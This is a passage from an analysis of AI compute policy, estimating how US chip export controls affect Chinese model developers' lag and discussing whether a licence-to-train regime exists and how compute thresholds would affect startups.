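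The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of the effect. Doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by about 3.3 months, other things being equal. The three million chips would have given Chinese companies four times as much compute, and a developer whose own supply grew in proportion would have cut its lag by about 6.6 months. The best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so by this estimate the controls could account for most of the gap. But the H200s would go to many kinds of company, and the leaders would keep adding chips too, so 6.6 months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

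Money limits some of these companies as much as law does. MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times their revenue on compute in 2025, and lifting the controls would not have covered that expense. DeepSeek is a better example of a developer held back by law. The $7.4 billion it raised in June 2026 is more than the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger has cost so far, so DeepSeek could have paid for a site of that size if anyone had been able to sell it the chips.

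On the other side, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have since shared publicly, and notes that the controls coincided with faster growth in Chinese chip production. V3 is a good example of the first effect. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the early controls, and its engineers wrote software to keep the processors busy while data moved.

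Chip scarcity probably pushed developers towards efficiency, but it may not have helped them on balance. DeepSeek could also have used its better methods on a larger cluster. Chinese companies keep trying to get more chips, which suggests that having fewer is not an advantage. The export controls may have helped Huawei much more than the model developers, since they gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

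The controls have also had gaps and changed over time, so they are a poor test of whether restricting compute keeps entrants out. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that this gives China about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is as much as Chinese companies owned a year earlier. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot trained it on chips it was not allowed to have.

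Judging by DeepSeek's difficulties, a compute rule has almost certainly held back a developer that could pay for more chips, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows which training runs it would have done with them. There is no comparable case under the laws that impose duties on developers of large models.

### A licence to train

No country appears to have required a developer to get a licence before training a model because of the amount of compute involved. New York and Illinois come closest in form, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law requires the regulator to judge whether the model is safe enough to train.

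China requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan were among the first to get it, in August 2023, alongside giants such as Baidu. Whether a service needs approval depends on its possible influence on public opinion rather than its compute, and developers apply after training their models. These approvals show that startups can get through a licensing process, at least when the government running it wants them to succeed.

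Requiring a licence to train would delay developers at a more expensive stage. If a review took six months, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it waited. A startup without a product would have to pay its staff, and perhaps the rent on its chips, out of its investors' money. The effect would also depend on the compute threshold. A licence required only above 10^26 FLOP would delay the leaders and give most followers six months to catch up, while one required above 10^24 would make nearly all the entrants wait.
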